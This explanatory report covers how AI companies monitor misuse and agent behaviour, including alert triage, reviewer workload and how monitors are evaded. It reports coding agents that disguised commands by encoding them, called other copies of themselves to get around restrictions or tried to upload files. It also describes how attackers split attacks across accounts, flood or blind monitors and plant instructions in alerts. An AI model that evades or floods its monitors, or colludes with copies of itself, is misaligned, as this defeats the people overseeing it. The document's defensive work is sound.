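Security teams have long used software to group alerts that share an account, network address, target or time, a practice called alert correlation. Thousands of failed logins on one machine, for example, become a single incident. This leaves fewer items to review and can reveal a pattern, but only if the related events share a recorded detail. Two accounts that ask for the same thing in different words may not share any such detail.

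Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by meaning instead (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model first summarises the topic of each conversation. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. A language model then gives each cluster a title and description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category.

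Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these groups because of the formats they used.

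Anthropic also used the clusters to look for errors in its safety classifiers. It compared how often the classifiers flagged the conversations in a cluster with how concerning Claude judged those conversations to be. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and security-related programming questions, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

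The method works only for behaviour that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot show that a kind of misuse is absent. They also warn that a broad label can obscure an important subtopic. For example, if 300 coordinated conversations are grouped with 20,000 ordinary ones about marketing, the cluster will probably be labelled as marketing.

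### Grouping requests as they arrive

Clio analyses a batch of past conversations, so an attack may be over before anyone sees the cluster. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups requests from different accounts as they arrive. It compares each new request with the average embedding of each existing cluster, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. If no cluster is close enough, the monitor starts a new one.

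An ordinary monitor also scores each request for suspicion, and every cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. If the sum of the highest few scores reaches a threshold, or if the new request is itself suspicious, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one. Ordinary requests in the cluster would lower the total in Wald's test, but they cannot do so here because only the highest scores count. But a large enough cluster of legitimate requests will contain several high scores by chance.

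The researchers split each of 50 attacks across several accounts and hid them in harmless transcripts of coding and web agents. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests. The table compares this monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
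|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |

Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show how quickly, because the monitors blocked different shares of harmless conversations at the two traffic volumes. With different settings and 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cross-account monitor caught 85% of attacks while blocking 4.3% of harmless conversations. The other monitor had to block 9% to catch as many.

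Blocking 1.5% of 10 million harmless conversations a day would mean 150,000 false alarms daily. The method adds little delay for about 99% of requests, so false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it than delay.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the alarm, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters and keep only the strongest evidence. They had designed the monitor for attacks divided among accounts, but it also caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safety rules, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt from different accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built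 up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

### Summaries of long agent sessions

Agents' sessions can be too long for a monitor to read hundreds of them together. In hierarchical summarisation, a language model summarises each part of the work, then summarises those summaries into an overview of a session, an account or a group of accounts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses this method to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which it launched in October 2024. The paper describes the method as promising but early research.

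Summaries can reveal a purpose that no single click shows, but they can also dilute evidence. A harmful step that takes up one line of a 10,000-line session may not seem important enough to mention. If each level of summarising has a 90% chance of keeping such a detail, the detail survives three levels only about 73% of the time. To reduce this loss, the company could pass the highest suspicion score and the passage that produced it up through every level, alongside the summary.

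### The GTG-1002 campaign

Investigating whole accounts can reveal misuse that is hard to see in single requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its software split the work into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to be security-firm employees testing defences.

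The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It found that activity had peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations a second, too fast for a person. The agents had taken in far more data than they wrote, which suggested to Anthropic that they were analysing stolen information. Anthropic estimated from the timing and volume of the activity that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. People mostly made decisions such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

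An authorised security test could also involve speed and heavy reading, so neither proves misuse. They became much stronger evidence when combined with the targets and the sequence of tasks. A monitor that scored one request at a time could not have used most of this information.

The case doesn't show how well such investigations work in general. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts the group used, how long it had been active before detection or how many innocent accounts looked similar, so outsiders cannot estimate recall or the false-positive rate. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so its report leaves out any work the group did with other companies' models. Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems for earlier detection and better methods for investigating distributed operations.

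### The costs of linking people and keeping records

To combine evidence from several accounts, a company has to decide which accounts belong together. Shared payment cards, devices or network addresses can suggest a link, but thousands of students may share a university's network address. Similar wording can also mislead. The identical prompts for sexual role-play came from coordinated accounts, but people copying a popular prompt from a forum could have produced a similar cluster.

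A group can be suspicious even though most of its members are innocent. Suppose 400 accounts send nearly the same requests about a piece of network equipment. An attacker controls 20 of them, and the other 380 belong to people following a tutorial. Banning the whole group would punish 19 innocent users for each attacker account banned. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this danger, and Anthropic does not take automatic action based only on Clio's clusters. Instead, a small number of authorised employees review the suspicious ones. This protects innocent users better than an automatic ban, but it uses part of the review budget.

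Detecting slow misuse also requires keeping records for a long time. If an account sends one suspicious request a week and the company deletes its records after 30 days, the company never has more than about four or five to combine. If each request doubles the odds of misuse, four raise them from one in a million to only 16 in a million. Instead of storing conversations, the company could keep a running sum of the evidence against each account. At eight bytes each, sums for a billion accounts would take up only 8 gigabytes. But a reviewer could not check whether a high sum was justified, and a banned user would have little evidence to contest. As a compromise, the company could keep the few most suspicious requests from each account.

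Privacy protections can conflict with detection. In its research on how people use Claude, Anthropic tells the model to leave private details out of summaries, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the remaining descriptions. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size, which would also hide a campaign of 40 conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops both the minimum size and the final check, and lets a small number of staff trace the results to individual accounts.

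Anthropic cannot use Clio to find patterns in the traffic of certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. An attacker who uses several companies' models leaves only part of the evidence with each company. To combine that evidence, the companies would have to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

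## Designing alerts for reviewers with limited time

Even after combining all its evidence, a company usually needs people to read the resulting alerts before it bans a customer or shuts down an agent. Alerts arrive irregularly, so long delays begin before the average number per day reaches what reviewers can handle. The earlier examples left this out by treating the review budget as a fixed number of alerts a day.

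### How delay grows near capacity

Suppose a team can clear 100 alerts an hour. Alerts arrive at random times, *λ* an hour on average, and the team reads them in order. The simplest model of a queue treats the team as one fast reviewer whose reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then

average delay = 1/(100 − *λ*) hours

| Alerts an hour | Average delay | Average number waiting or under review |
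|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |
| 105 | keeps growing | grows by 5 an hour |

An increase from 90 alerts an hour to 99 is only 10%, but it makes the delay ten times as long. At 90 alerts an hour, the team has nothing to read 10% of the time. It needs this spare time to catch up after busy periods, so cutting staff to eliminate it will cause long delays. For the same reason, a small reduction in alerts can greatly shorten the delay. If the company removed enough duplicates to get from 99 alerts an hour to 89, the average delay would fall from an hour to about five and a half minutes.

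A more realistic model gives similar results near capacity. With ten reviewers who each take six minutes per alert, the average delay would be about 10 minutes at 90 alerts an hour and 64 minutes at 99. These are long-run averages, and if the queue is empty when a shift starts, delays may not reach these levels before it ends.

A busy team also recovers slowly from a burst of alerts. If a team can review 100 alerts an hour and normally gets 90, it can clear only 10 extra alerts an hour, so it would need 50 hours to clear 500 extra alerts caused by a faulty update. If it normally gets 60, it would need 12.5 hours. Attackers can also cause such bursts on purpose.

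### What priority does to the rest of the queue

In a priority queue, reviewers open urgent alerts before all others. Suppose 10 of the 99 alerts an hour are urgent. The average delay for urgent alerts falls from an hour to about 1.3 minutes, while the delay for the other 89 rises to 67 minutes. This is well worth it if the company can tell which alerts are urgent. If it marks 95 of the 99 as urgent, the average delay for those 95 is more than 12 minutes.

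Prioritizing alerts does not increase the number a team can read. Suppose a team can read 100 alerts an hour, and 10 urgent and 100 ordinary ones arrive each hour. The urgent alerts still wait little more than a minute, but the team can read only 90 of the ordinary ones. If 20 low-priority alerts also arrive each hour, nobody reads them.

Some low-priority alerts will be real cases that the company ranked wrongly, and if nobody reads them, nobody will discover the mistake. The company could raise an alert's rank the longer it waits, although in an overloaded queue old alerts would eventually delay urgent ones. It could instead reserve 5 of every 100 reviews for randomly chosen low-priority alerts. Alerts that expire unread should have their own label in the records, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake them for cases that a reviewer has cleared.

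### Reviewers miss rare targets

A review can also reach the wrong answer. People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner resembling airport baggage screening, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and transport security officers also show this effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped images of known cancers into the ordinary work of a breast-screening centre. Readers missed more than twice as many of these cancers as when the same images appeared in a set with many cancers.

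For someone who reviews alerts, the relevant prevalence is the alerts' precision (the share that are correct) rather than the base rate of misuse in all traffic. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and its reviewers miss targets at the rates found in the 2005 experiment. The reviewers would recognise 63% of all harmful requests if 1% of alerts were correct, and 84% if half were. Better precision could therefore help them find more misuse as well as save time. The experiments used images, so the same percentages may not apply to agent trajectories.

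*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation in which observers have one threshold for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, observers demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects changes much less.

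Telling reviewers whether each decision was right can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only when participants received this feedback. Most of the feedback confirmed that no target was there, so participants probably learned to expect none. Feedback that emphasised misses had the opposite effect in a simulated mammography task.

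Researchers have had little success removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of images with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Students searched for a letter T among L-shaped figures in 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 test images that all contained a T and told participants afterwards whether they had found it. With the test images added, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without a significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment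 with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the test images. The researchers concluded that the test images worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

Airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. A company could similarly put known examples of misuse in its review queue. These examples might do little to help reviewers catch new attacks that look different, and they would take up some of the reviewers' time. In the students' experiment, one image in six was a test. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is less encouraging, because it found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

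### Alarm fatigue

People who get too many false alarms may stop responding to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Hospital monitors that track vital signs sound so often that some staff turn down the volume or change the settings. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 deaths from ignored alarms between 2005 and 2008. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had reports of 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries over several years, and issued a warning in 2013. The two counts differ too much for either to be a good estimate of the total, and neither measures how often staff were right to ignore an alarm.

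A true alert can become useless when there are too many others. In June 2009, two trains collided in Washington, DC, because a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The control system generated alerts about such circuits, but it produced about 8,000 a week, or one every 76 seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

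### What security analysts say about false alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Some worked in centres that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Even if every analyst worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would have less than six seconds per alert.

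The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Most of the false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detected its target but the activity was legitimate. One rule correctly identified outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep using. Another looked for database commands that attackers use to delete tables, such as DROP TABLE, and raised an alarm every time a customer's shop sold a piece of furniture called a drop table.

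A more accurate detector would still raise the Java alerts, so analysts need context, such as a list of the old software each customer has decided to keep. In another case, analysts investigated a large amount of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. A shared record of planned changes would have saved them the work.

This distinction may help explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a serious problem. An analyst who counts only a tool's mistakes as false positives will report far fewer than one who counts every alarm that needs no action. But Alahmadi and colleagues' sample was small and not random, and most of the centres were in Britain and served the security industry.

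Incentives also affect how analysts handle alerts. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick decisions. Others monitor networks for outside customers, and their analysts pass on doubtful alarms because they fear blame or fines for missing something. This can shift excess alerts to the customer without reducing their number.

In 2013, attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target, although its new malware detector had raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many security teams avoid automatic action because they fear a false alarm will disrupt the business, but they then depend entirely on people to respond to alarms.

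Analysts may also reach the right decision without being able to justify it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases (a rough figure, given so few participants), the employees correctly judged whether the alarm indicated a real problem, but they rarely gave a correct justification. If a company relies on reviewers' reasons when it bans a customer, the alert should show the evidence behind its score, such as the exact command and the file it affected.

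### Limits from process control

Operators of refineries and chemical plants had similar trouble before language models existed. In July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms as one of several causes of a poor response. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, the displays gave no adequate overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the plant running when they should have shut it down.

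The accident influenced EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems that a British association of industrial companies first published in 1999. Under the guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, uses similar figures and defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. It recommends that a plant be in flood less than about 1% of the time. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the flood threshold.

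A company could not simply copy these numbers, because operators handle alarms while running a plant, whereas a reviewer may do nothing but read alerts. Other parts of the guidance transfer more easily. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely operator response, so anything that needs no response belongs in a log. Both documents also suggest giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, which agrees with the arithmetic of priority queues.

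### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, reads what an agent saw and did, including its tool calls and written reasoning. The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sorts suspicious cases by severity, and OpenAI sends the more severe ones for human review within 30 minutes. OpenAI found agents that had disguised commands by encoding them, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet, but as of March it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming. It set new rules for paging staff after the Hugging Face intrusion that July.

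OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, or one per 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories. Even if all the alerts had come in a single month, reviewers would have had only about 33 a day. This shows that a monitor can read every trajectory without overwhelming reviewers with alerts at this level, at least when a capable model does the reading. OpenAI's internal traffic is also far smaller than ChatGPT's, so monitoring all of it costs less.

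The flag rate does not show how good the monitor is. For example, both hypothetical cases in this table would produce 1,000 alerts from 20 million trajectories.

| | Trajectories that deserved an alert | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Poor monitor | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 5% |

OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other cases. This is some evidence against the second row, but employees are most likely to notice obvious behaviour. The number of moderate alerts also leaves out the work caused by less severe ones.

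The unmonitored 0.1% could also matter. If that means 0.1% of trajectories, about 20,000 went unmonitored in this example, 20 times the number of moderate alerts. The unmonitored trajectories came mainly from custom or local setups, so they may differ from the rest. OpenAI said it was working to cover them.

A 30-minute target is also harder to meet than an average delay of 30 minutes. In the simple queue at the start of this section, 0.7% of alerts would take more than 30 minutes at 90 arrivals an hour, 8% at 95 and 61% at 99. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so a company still needs automatic blocks for actions it could not reverse.

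### Grouping duplicates and judging severity

One fault or one busy user can produce hundreds of nearly identical alerts. If 40 of the 99 alerts in an hour have the same cause, combining them into one leaves 60 and cuts the average delay from an hour to 1.5 minutes. The combined alert should show the number of events, when they began and the most serious example, because a reviewer who opens only a typical event could miss a serious one.

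Closing such a group permanently is risky. If analysts suppress all alerts about a company's outdated Java, they will not see an alert when an attacker exploits it. A safer rule would suppress alerts only for the machines and versions that the company has accepted, expire after a few months, and reopen the group if the activity changes.

An alert's severity should depend on what would happen if the alert were correct, not on how likely it is to be correct. The same command may be harmless in an isolated test environment and disastrous on a production server, so the monitor needs information about what the agent has permission to do.

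An alert's severity can depend on whether reviewers judge it by apparent intent or by possible harm. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent received hundreds of automated requests for the time and eventually answered with text telling the supposed user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. But if another program had obeyed the text, the keys would have been deleted regardless of why the agent wrote it.

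### Ranking by what review can change

Reviewers can still waste time on serious alerts if it is too late to do anything about them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking a language model's answers for review by this formula:

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

*r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how serious the error would be, and *q* is the cost of the review. For misuse, *c* could instead be the share of the harm that the company could still prevent. The table ranks four invented alerts at the bank described in the first section.

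| Alert | Chance it is correct | Harm if correct | Share still preventable | Minutes to review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit files in an email waiting to be sent | 10% | 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.90 |
| Credit files sent yesterday | 60% | 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.30 |
| Abusive message | 90% | 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.23 |
| Intrusion spread over several days | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 120 | 0.21 |

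The email waiting to be sent comes first when the bank ranks these alerts by value per minute of review, even though the abusive message has the highest probability.

The ranking can still go wrong with long reviews. If a reviewer has two hours left and works down the list, reviewing the first three alerts takes 32 minutes and prevents about 15 units of harm on average. The remaining 88 minutes are too short to review the intrusion alert, but reviewing it first would have prevented 25 units. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is only an approximation when reviews differ in length. A company could avoid the problem by having a separate team for long investigations.

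The researchers, who work for the Korean company Tynapse, tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had introduced errors into half of the answers. With time to review 20% of the answers, reviewers would have seen about the same number of wrong ones whether they ranked by risk or by review value. But ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that reviewers could correct directly from the evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk.

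Ranking by review value left only 7% of wrong numbers unreviewed, but it left every answer that overstated the scope of a claim unreviewed, because such answers are hard to correct. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, it left more unreviewed than ranking by risk did. For misuse, this would be dangerous, since a complicated intrusion may be both the hardest case to resolve and the most harmful.

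No people took part in the test, and the researchers assigned the values for severity and ease of correction. The advantage usually remained after random changes to the values for ease of correction, but it disappeared in about 16% of trials with the largest changes. Even their lowest error rate, 5%, is far above the base rate of serious misuse. A company would also have to estimate *c* for its own alerts, perhaps from records of what earlier reviews achieved.

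### Alerting on the speed of failure

For service faults, a company can avoid many alerts by first deciding how many failures it will tolerate. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and the company allows 0.1% of them to fail over 30 days, which is 30,000 failures. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up the allowance in 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, in three days.

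Google's engineers suggest paging someone if the burn rate averages at least 14.4 over an hour, which uses 2% of a 30-day allowance. Here that means a failure rate of 1.44%, or about 600 failed requests in the hour. A fault that makes 10% of requests fail for one minute causes only about 70 failures, so it doesn't need to wake anyone. The engineers also require a high burn rate over the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does. An alert with a lower limit over a longer period can catch slower failures and create a task for the next working day.

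This method does not solve dilution. In the earlier example, where an update breaks all 500 daily requests from one small customer, the overall burn rate would rise by only 0.5, so the company would need a separate allowance for that customer. Burn rates are also unsuitable for serious misuse, because a company can't wait for several customers to lose their credit files before investigating.

### Tripwires

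A tripwire is something that legitimate work almost never touches, such as a fake password that opens no real account. An attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of an intrusion, however much legitimate traffic there is.

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs a day, and 10 of them are harmful. An agent uses the fake password in 20% of harmful runs and in one legitimate run in 10 million. The tripwire then produces two correct alerts and one false alarm a day. The monitor in the earlier example found nine of the ten harmful events but raised about 10,000 false alarms. The tripwire misses eight of the ten, so it cannot replace the monitor, but its three daily alerts add little to reviewers' workload and belong at the top of the queue.

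It is hard to find a tripwire that legitimate work never sets off. A backup program copies every file, including decoys, and a coding agent may open every file in a folder while looking for a bug. An alert on attempts to use the fake password in a decoy file would avoid most of these false alarms, although an agent might innocently try any password it found in order to finish its task. Encoded commands would make a poor tripwire because ordinary programs encode data all the time.

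An attacker who recognises the decoys can avoid them, so the company has to vary them and keep their locations secret. Its own staff may then trigger them by accident. If legitimate runs touch the decoy once in 10,000 instead of once in 10 million, the same service will get 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Triage by language models

A language model can group, summarise and rank alerts, and close those that look harmless. It can read a long trajectory in seconds. If it assesses each alert separately, earlier false alarms do not worsen its judgement.

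Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 false alarms and nine correct alerts a day. A triage model closes 98% of the false alarms but also 10% of the correct alerts, leaving about 200 false alarms and eight correct alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours instead of 834, and precision rises from 0.09% to about 4%. Reviewers might also miss a smaller share of the remaining harmful cases, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common (the prevalence effect). If they missed 30% without triage and 22% with it, they would recognise about 6.3 harmful cases a day either way.

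The model's errors are much harder to see than the improvement. It closes about one correct alert a day, along with 9,800 false ones. A reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen closed alerts every day will take more than three months on average to find one of these mistakes. Checking the alerts that two different models disagree on might be quicker, but would miss mistakes that both make.

The monitor and the triage model are likely to share such mistakes if they are similar. A triage model may accept an attacker's claim to be a security tester, much as the judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* accepted agents' confident closing messages. An alert's text can also contain instructions from the attacker, which might cause the triage model to close the alert. OpenAI runs several monitors on each internal trajectory, including older models, partly because a model might fail to report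 misbehaviour by another copy of itself.

Even when the triage model leaves an alert open, its summary may omit the one suspicious command, so the alert should include the original passage. A cautious company could begin by letting the model group and rank alerts but not close them. If the volume later makes automatic closing necessary, the company could exempt alerts about severe harm and keep full records of closed alerts long enough to reopen them when new evidence appears.

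## Deliberate flooding and gradual shifting of the baseline

An attacker can flood a monitor with extra traffic to use up its computing capacity, so that some requests go unread, or to fill the reviewers' queue with false alarms. Flooding can also happen by accident, for example when a customer's program gets stuck in a loop. If a monitor learns what is normal from recent traffic, an attacker can also shift this baseline until misuse looks ordinary. This may take only a little extra traffic over many weeks, so a limit that stops a flood may not protect the baseline.

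### When the monitor can't read everything

Suppose a monitor can read 150 requests a second and normally gets 100. A flood raises traffic to 500 a second, which is 350 more than the monitor can read. The company can let the excess through unread, hold it until the monitor has time, or refuse it. In the table, the monitor reads requests chosen at random, or in order of arrival if the company holds the excess.

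| Policy | Effect | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the excess through | 70% of requests go unread, so recall falls from 90% to 27% | Victims of the misuse that the monitor misses |
| Hold the excess | After ten minutes, 210,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits 23 minutes | Customers, who get late answers |
| Refuse the excess | 70% of requests fail | Customers, who get no answer |

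If the company lets through requests that the monitor has no capacity to check, an attacker has a reason to flood the monitor just before misusing the service. Refusing those requests lets anyone interrupt the service by flooding the monitor. Holding them until they can be checked works best for short bursts. If this flood ended after ten minutes, the monitor would need another 70 minutes to catch up.

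The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) covers the same choice for computer networks. It distinguishes passive sensors, which read a copy of the traffic, from inline sensors, which the traffic must pass through. An overloaded passive sensor may skip some traffic and miss an attack, while an overloaded inline sensor can delay or interrupt the network. The guide recommends inline sensors that detect high load and then either pass certain kinds of traffic with little or no analysis or drop low-priority traffic.

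A classifier that can stop a chatbot's answer is like an inline sensor, while a monitor that processes logs afterwards is like a passive one. If the logs are complete, the log monitor can process the excess entries after the flood, so the company's review is delayed but no evidence is lost.

When the monitor is overloaded, the choice between letting a request through unread and refusing it should depend on how much damage the request could do. Suppose one request in a million would cause $1 million of damage, and the monitor would stop 90% of these. Letting a request through unread would cost 90 cents on average, which may well be more than the cost of refusing it. If each harmful request would cause only $1,000 of damage, letting a request through unread would cost less than a tenth of a cent on average. During a deliberate flood, the cost could be much higher because the attacker may be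 sending harmful requests at that moment. A company could let an agent keep reading files during an overload but hold any step that sends money or deletes data.

### Limits for each account

A limit on each account can stop a flood before the company has to make this choice. Suppose the 100 normal requests a second come from 1,000 accounts and the other 400 come from one account. A limit of 5 requests a second per account cuts total traffic to 105 requests a second, which the monitor can handle, and affects only the flooding account.

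The same limit would do nothing if the 400 requests came from 100 accounts sending 4 each. The company could apply a shared limit to accounts with the same payment card, or give new accounts a lower limit until they have some history. Both measures also affect honest users, such as a business that has just signed up with a large backlog. Such a business would need a quick way to ask for a higher limit.

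The limit should cover the monitor's work as well as the number of requests. In the earlier staged-screening example, the average request took 3 units of work because only 2% went on to the expensive monitor. If all of an account's requests go to both monitors, each takes 101 units, almost 34 times as much. Long prompts also increase the work per request. Scarfone and Mell similarly note that makers rate network sensors on a "typical" mix of traffic, but that a sensor's real capacity depends on the kinds of traffic and the depth of analysis.

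### Reserved capacity and skipped work

A company can also reserve part of the monitor's capacity for high-risk traffic. Suppose agents with access to payments or production servers normally send 20 of the 100 requests a second. If the company reserves 30 of the 150 requests a second that the monitor can handle for them, a flood of chatbot messages cannot leave these agents unmonitored. Some of the reserve will usually be idle, but the monitor can use it for other work if it frees the capacity immediately when an agent needs it. The company should assign the reserve based on agents' permissions, because an attacker can write anything in a request. It also needs to limit how much of the reserve each account can use.

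Dividing traffic among several monitors can make an attack harder to detect. Network operators often do this to balance the load or to examine the most important machines more closely. Scarfone and Mell warn that two monitors may both miss an attack if each receives only one step of it and that step looks harmless alone. A company that divides its traffic should therefore send each account's requests to the same monitor or combine the monitors' results afterwards.

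When the monitor still has too much to read, it should skip the checks least likely to change a decision. If 400 of the 500 requests a second are nearly identical, reading one in ten of them leaves 140 a second, which is within the monitor's capacity. The company should choose this sample at random, since an attacker could hide a harmful variant among the copies. Even exact copies are safe to skip only if they would have the same effect.

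During an overload, less thorough monitoring is usually better than none. With staged screening, the company can raise the threshold for sending requests to the second-stage monitor, while the first-stage monitor still checks every request. It should also review a small random sample of the requests it would otherwise skip, or an attacker who learns which requests are dropped first can count on theirs going unread. Skipped requests, like alerts that expire unread, need their own label in the log.

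### Treating overload as an alert

An overload should trigger its own alert, because the flood may be meant to hide something else. Scarfone and Mell describe an attack called blinding, in which the attacker sets off many alerts with harmless traffic while carrying out the real attack separately. The attacker hopes that the sensor will fail or that nobody will notice the real alerts. Many sensors can recognise the common blinding tools, warn administrators once, and ignore the rest of the activity.

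This protects the sensor, but ignoring too much would help the attacker. A careful company would suppress only alerts that match the flood's pattern and keep the records. The overload alert should show when the monitor fell behind, what share of traffic went unread and which high-risk actions were in that share. Once the flood ends, the monitor can read those actions first. Investigators should also look at quiet accounts that were active at the same time, since the flooding accounts may have done nothing but send the flood.

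The guide is old. According to NIST's record, a draft revision of Scarfone and Mell's text appeared in 2012 but never became final. NIST has since retired the draft because the comments on it no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threats. The guide's advice on overload, which depends mostly on arithmetic, has aged better than its advice on particular products.

### Flooding the reviewers

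An attacker who can overload the people who read a monitor's alerts may not need to overload the monitor itself. In the earlier queue examples, a team that was already busy could take days to recover from a few hundred extra alerts. An attacker may also aim to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off, as Kloft and Laskov (2010) mention in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

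Reviewers can limit the damage from flooding by taking one alert from each account in turn. Suppose one account causes 500 alerts just before 40 other accounts cause one each, and the team reads 100 an hour. If reviewers read in order of arrival, they need five hours to reach the other 40. If they take turns among accounts, they reach all 41 within 25 minutes, and they can group the rest of the 500 into one alert. Taking turns does not help if the 500 alerts come from 500 accounts, so the company then has to group them by content.

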